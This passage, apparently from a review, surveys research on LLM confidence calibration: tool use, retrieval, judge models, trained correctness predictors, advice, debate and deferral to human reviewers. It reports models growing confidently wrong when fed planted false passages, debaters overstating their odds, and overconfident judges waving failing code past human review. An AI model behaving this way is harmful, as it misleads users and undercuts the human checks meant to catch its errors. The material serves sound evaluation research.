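Xuan and colleagues suggest that Python lowers confidence because faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, relevant or not. The pattern was stronger in versions of the model with extra training in using the tools.

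The Python result is weaker evidence of better calibration than it first appears. The model was still more than 90% confident in its wrong answers. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell by 15 points, while its confidence in wrong answers fell by only 6, so it may have become more overconfident overall. A larger model that uses Python well might behave differently.

### Looking up documents

A retrieved document may state the model's answer but still be wrong or concern a different question. Retrieval helps most when the model lacks the fact. In the study by Lacombe and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched climate scientists' confidence labels 89.3% of the time with a search tool and 48.7% without one. This is close to a best case, because the search could find the labels in public reports.

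To save time, a system might search only when the model is unsure. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) tested the idea on three sets of medical questions:

| Question set | Accuracy, without → with documents | Answers corrected / spoiled | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 72.2% → 74.6% | 23 / 17 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.8% → 79.4% | 11 / 13 | 0.891 |
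| MedXpertQA | 14.8% → 26.0% | 66 / 13 | 0.506 |

On MedXpertQA, where documents helped by far the most, the model's confidence was no better than guessing at identifying its mistakes. This may be because a model that knows little about a subject also can't tell which of its answers are wrong, but three datasets are too few to establish a general rule.

False documents can lead a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) took 74 questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and supplied three invented passages supporting a wrong answer to each. GPT-4o then answered 57% of them wrong. It answered 38% wrong when the passages came from Wikipedia, perhaps because some didn't contain the answer. Warning the model that the text might be wrong is not enough to prevent this. In *When Context Misleads*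 (2026), misleading text lowered Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 91.5% to 42.0% despite such a warning.

The wrong answers also became more assertive. Yigit-Sert rated the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (definite), and GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with false passages than with Wikipedia ones. The sample is small and the ratings are one researcher's judgment. Some of the "wrong" answers given with Wikipedia passages may have been admissions that the passages didn't settle the question.

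Text that is true but irrelevant can raise a model's confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two open models a passage containing the right answer, then added two more passages. When the extra passages were irrelevant, average confidence rose and AUROC fell. When they contradicted the right answer, the models had good reason for doubt, but their confidence stayed about the same, and ECE increased by 32% for one model and 35% for the other.

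Incomplete evidence has a similar effect. If a model is asked for the mayor of the town where a painter was born, finding the town can make it more confident in a guessed name. *Anchored Confabulation* (2026) reports that partial evidence increases confident wrong answers before complete evidence reduces them. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that when a model had repeated a wrong answer after being asked again, evidence corrected it only if the text contained the right answer.

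A system should base its confidence on whether a passage actually states the answer, not on whether the search found any text. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models were very well calibrated when at least one retrieved document supported the right answer, and less well calibrated when none did. But software that checks for such support can still accept a false passage, so it also needs some measure of how reliable the source is.

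### Asking a second model to judge

A second model can review work that no test or document covers, such as a legal argument. Its verdict depends on the information it has, and it may make the same mistakes as the model it is reviewing.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had models fix 100 software problems, then asked a fresh copy of the same model how likely each fix was to work. The reviewer could read the code but not run it. In a second version, the instructions told it to look for bugs before giving its estimate:

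| Model | Fixes that worked | Average estimate, ordinary review | AUROC, ordinary review → bug search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The bug search lowered ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude, at about twice the cost. GPT's estimates fell by almost the same amount for working fixes (0.11) as for failed ones (0.12), so the search did little to help tell them apart. Platt scaling of the ordinary reviews did far better, with an ECE of 0.01. Claude's estimates fell by 0.16 for failed fixes and 0.08 for working ones, so its bug search seems to have found some real faults, but with only 100 problems, that difference could be due to chance.

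Using several different models doesn't guarantee independent predictions. When the three models predicted success or failure before any work had started, they all agreed on 87% of the problems, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the problems, and 38% of those shared predictions were correct. Counting votes would have made the system more confident in shared mistakes.

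Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, score several judge models on how well each one's verdicts predict the others', without using answers known to be correct. They prove that this scoring rewards honest reporting, and they report gains in factual accuracy. But judges that share an error will still agree on it when they report honestly.

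### Training a separate predictor on many models' records

A second model can sometimes judge a model's answers better than the model itself can. Xiao and colleagues trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict whether each of them had answered exam questions from MMLU correctly. When the predictors could read the answers, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both its own answers and Llama's. Qwen also answered more of the questions correctly, 83.5% compared with Llama's 78.3%.

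To remove that advantage, the team hid the answers. Llama then predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Always predicting "right" would also have scored about 78%, so this comparison is weaker than it looks. But other tests, which used no extra training and covered more model families, gave similar results. These results agree with the finding from probes that a model has little, if any, private information about whether its answers are correct.

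If a model has no special insight into its own answers, an outside predictor can learn from many models at once. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, with roughly 10,000 examples from each. Every example contained a question, the name of the model, its full response and a mark for right or wrong. For a new response, the predictor's confidence is the probability it gives to the token "yes" when asked whether the response is correct. Its results on three models, compared with those models' own estimates, were:

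| Model judged | ECE, own estimate → predictor | AUROC, own estimate → predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.200 → 0.025 | 0.584 → 0.849 |
| Phi-3-mini (not in the training records) | 0.042 → 0.017 | 0.643 → 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B (not in the training records) | 0.074 → 0.029 | 0.861 → 0.877 |

The predictor improved both calibration and discrimination, even for models whose records it had never seen. The method trains the predictor but not the model that answers the questions. Once trained, the predictor takes about an eighth of a second per answer, far less time than a judge needs to read similar past cases and reason about them.

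Xiao and colleagues also trained versions of the predictor on less information to learn which information it uses. A version given only the question could learn which subjects models tend to get wrong. Adding the chosen answer improved accuracy, because the predictor could check it against its own knowledge. Adding the full response improved accuracy further, so the way a model words and explains an answer also helps predict whether it is correct.

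The predictor's calibration did not carry over to a new kind of question. On trivia, its AUROC was 0.896, about the same as that of a predictor trained on trivia (0.895), but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023. Fitting a correction curve on 5% of the trivia data, or about 700 marked answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. This small sample was enough because the predictor already ranked the answers well and only its probabilities had to be corrected.

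### How models respond to advice and debate

An operator can also give the outside opinion to the original model and let it revise its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this. Gemma 3 12B, the main model tested, chose between two latitudes for a city. It then received advice presented as coming from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The adviser was fictitious, so the researchers could control its answer and stated accuracy.

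Bayes' rule gives the correct response. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to

$$\frac{0.8\times0.3}{0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.7}\approx 63\%$$

and it should keep its answer. Gemma departed from this rule in two ways. When it could see its earlier answer, it changed its mind in 13.1% of cases, compared with 32.5% when the researchers hid that answer. Just seeing the answer, with no advice, left its confidence about 21 percentage points too high.

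Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its earlier answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had nearly the right effect. Advice that is 50% accurate on a two-option question is no better than a coin toss, so it should change nothing. Yet Gemma usually switched when such advice opposed an answer it had given with less than about 77% confidence. GPT-4o showed both tendencies too.

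An operator can avoid these errors by having software record the model's first confidence, get the check's result separately and combine the two using the check's measured error rates.

Debate doesn't reliably make models less confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 debates on public policy among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so the average should be 50%. The average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more.

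When models debated copies of themselves, their average confidence that they would win rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the instructions also said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence began at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%. The models had to argue an assigned side and estimate how a judge would rule, which differs from judging whether a factual answer is right. A debate might still help an independent judge by bringing out evidence, but the debaters' confidence is a poor guide to which side has the better case.

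### Declining to answer or asking a person

If confidence is still low after a check, the system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person. In the first example, the system would show only the 755 answers that passed, raising accuracy from 70% to 88%. It would leave 245 questions unanswered, including 35 that the model had answered correctly.

A check that often rejects right answers would make the system withhold many more of them. With the error rates of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests, the system would show only 386 of 1,000 answers, 91% of them right, and would withhold 349 right answers.

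A system that can better distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones can answer more questions at the same error rate. When errors were limited to 5% of the answers shown, using the predictor trained by Xiao and colleagues instead of Llama3-70B's own confidence let the system answer 30.0% more questions. Answering less often may achieve little if wrong answers often have high confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang found that withholding the least certain programs did not consistently improve the accuracy of the rest, and sometimes reduced it, because many failing programs had high confidence. Telling models they could decline also didn't reliably make them withhold their wrong programs.

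Where a person is available, the cutoff depends on what mistakes and reviews cost. If a wrong answer costs C, a review costs R and the reviewer is always right, a review is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,C > R$$

With mistakes at $50 and reviews at $10, the system should pass on any answer below 80% confidence. For the 1,000 answers in the first example, ignoring the cost of the check itself:

| Policy | Answers reviewed | Wrong answers shown | Total cost |
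|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 300 | $15,000 |
| Review answers that fail the check | 245 | 90 | $6,950 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | $10,000 |

Reviewing everything would be cheaper if a review cost less than about $6. Choosing the right policy requires calibrated confidence, because the formula compares p with actual costs, but the saving from reviewing only some answers comes from discrimination.

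An overconfident judge sends too few answers to human reviewers. In the software experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, ordinary reviews assigned at least 70% confidence to 72% of failing fixes, so a system with a 70% cutoff would have accepted those fixes without human review. The bug search reduced that share to 45%.

Human reviews also supply marked answers for updating the correction formula, but only for answers the system doubted, so they don't replace random checks.
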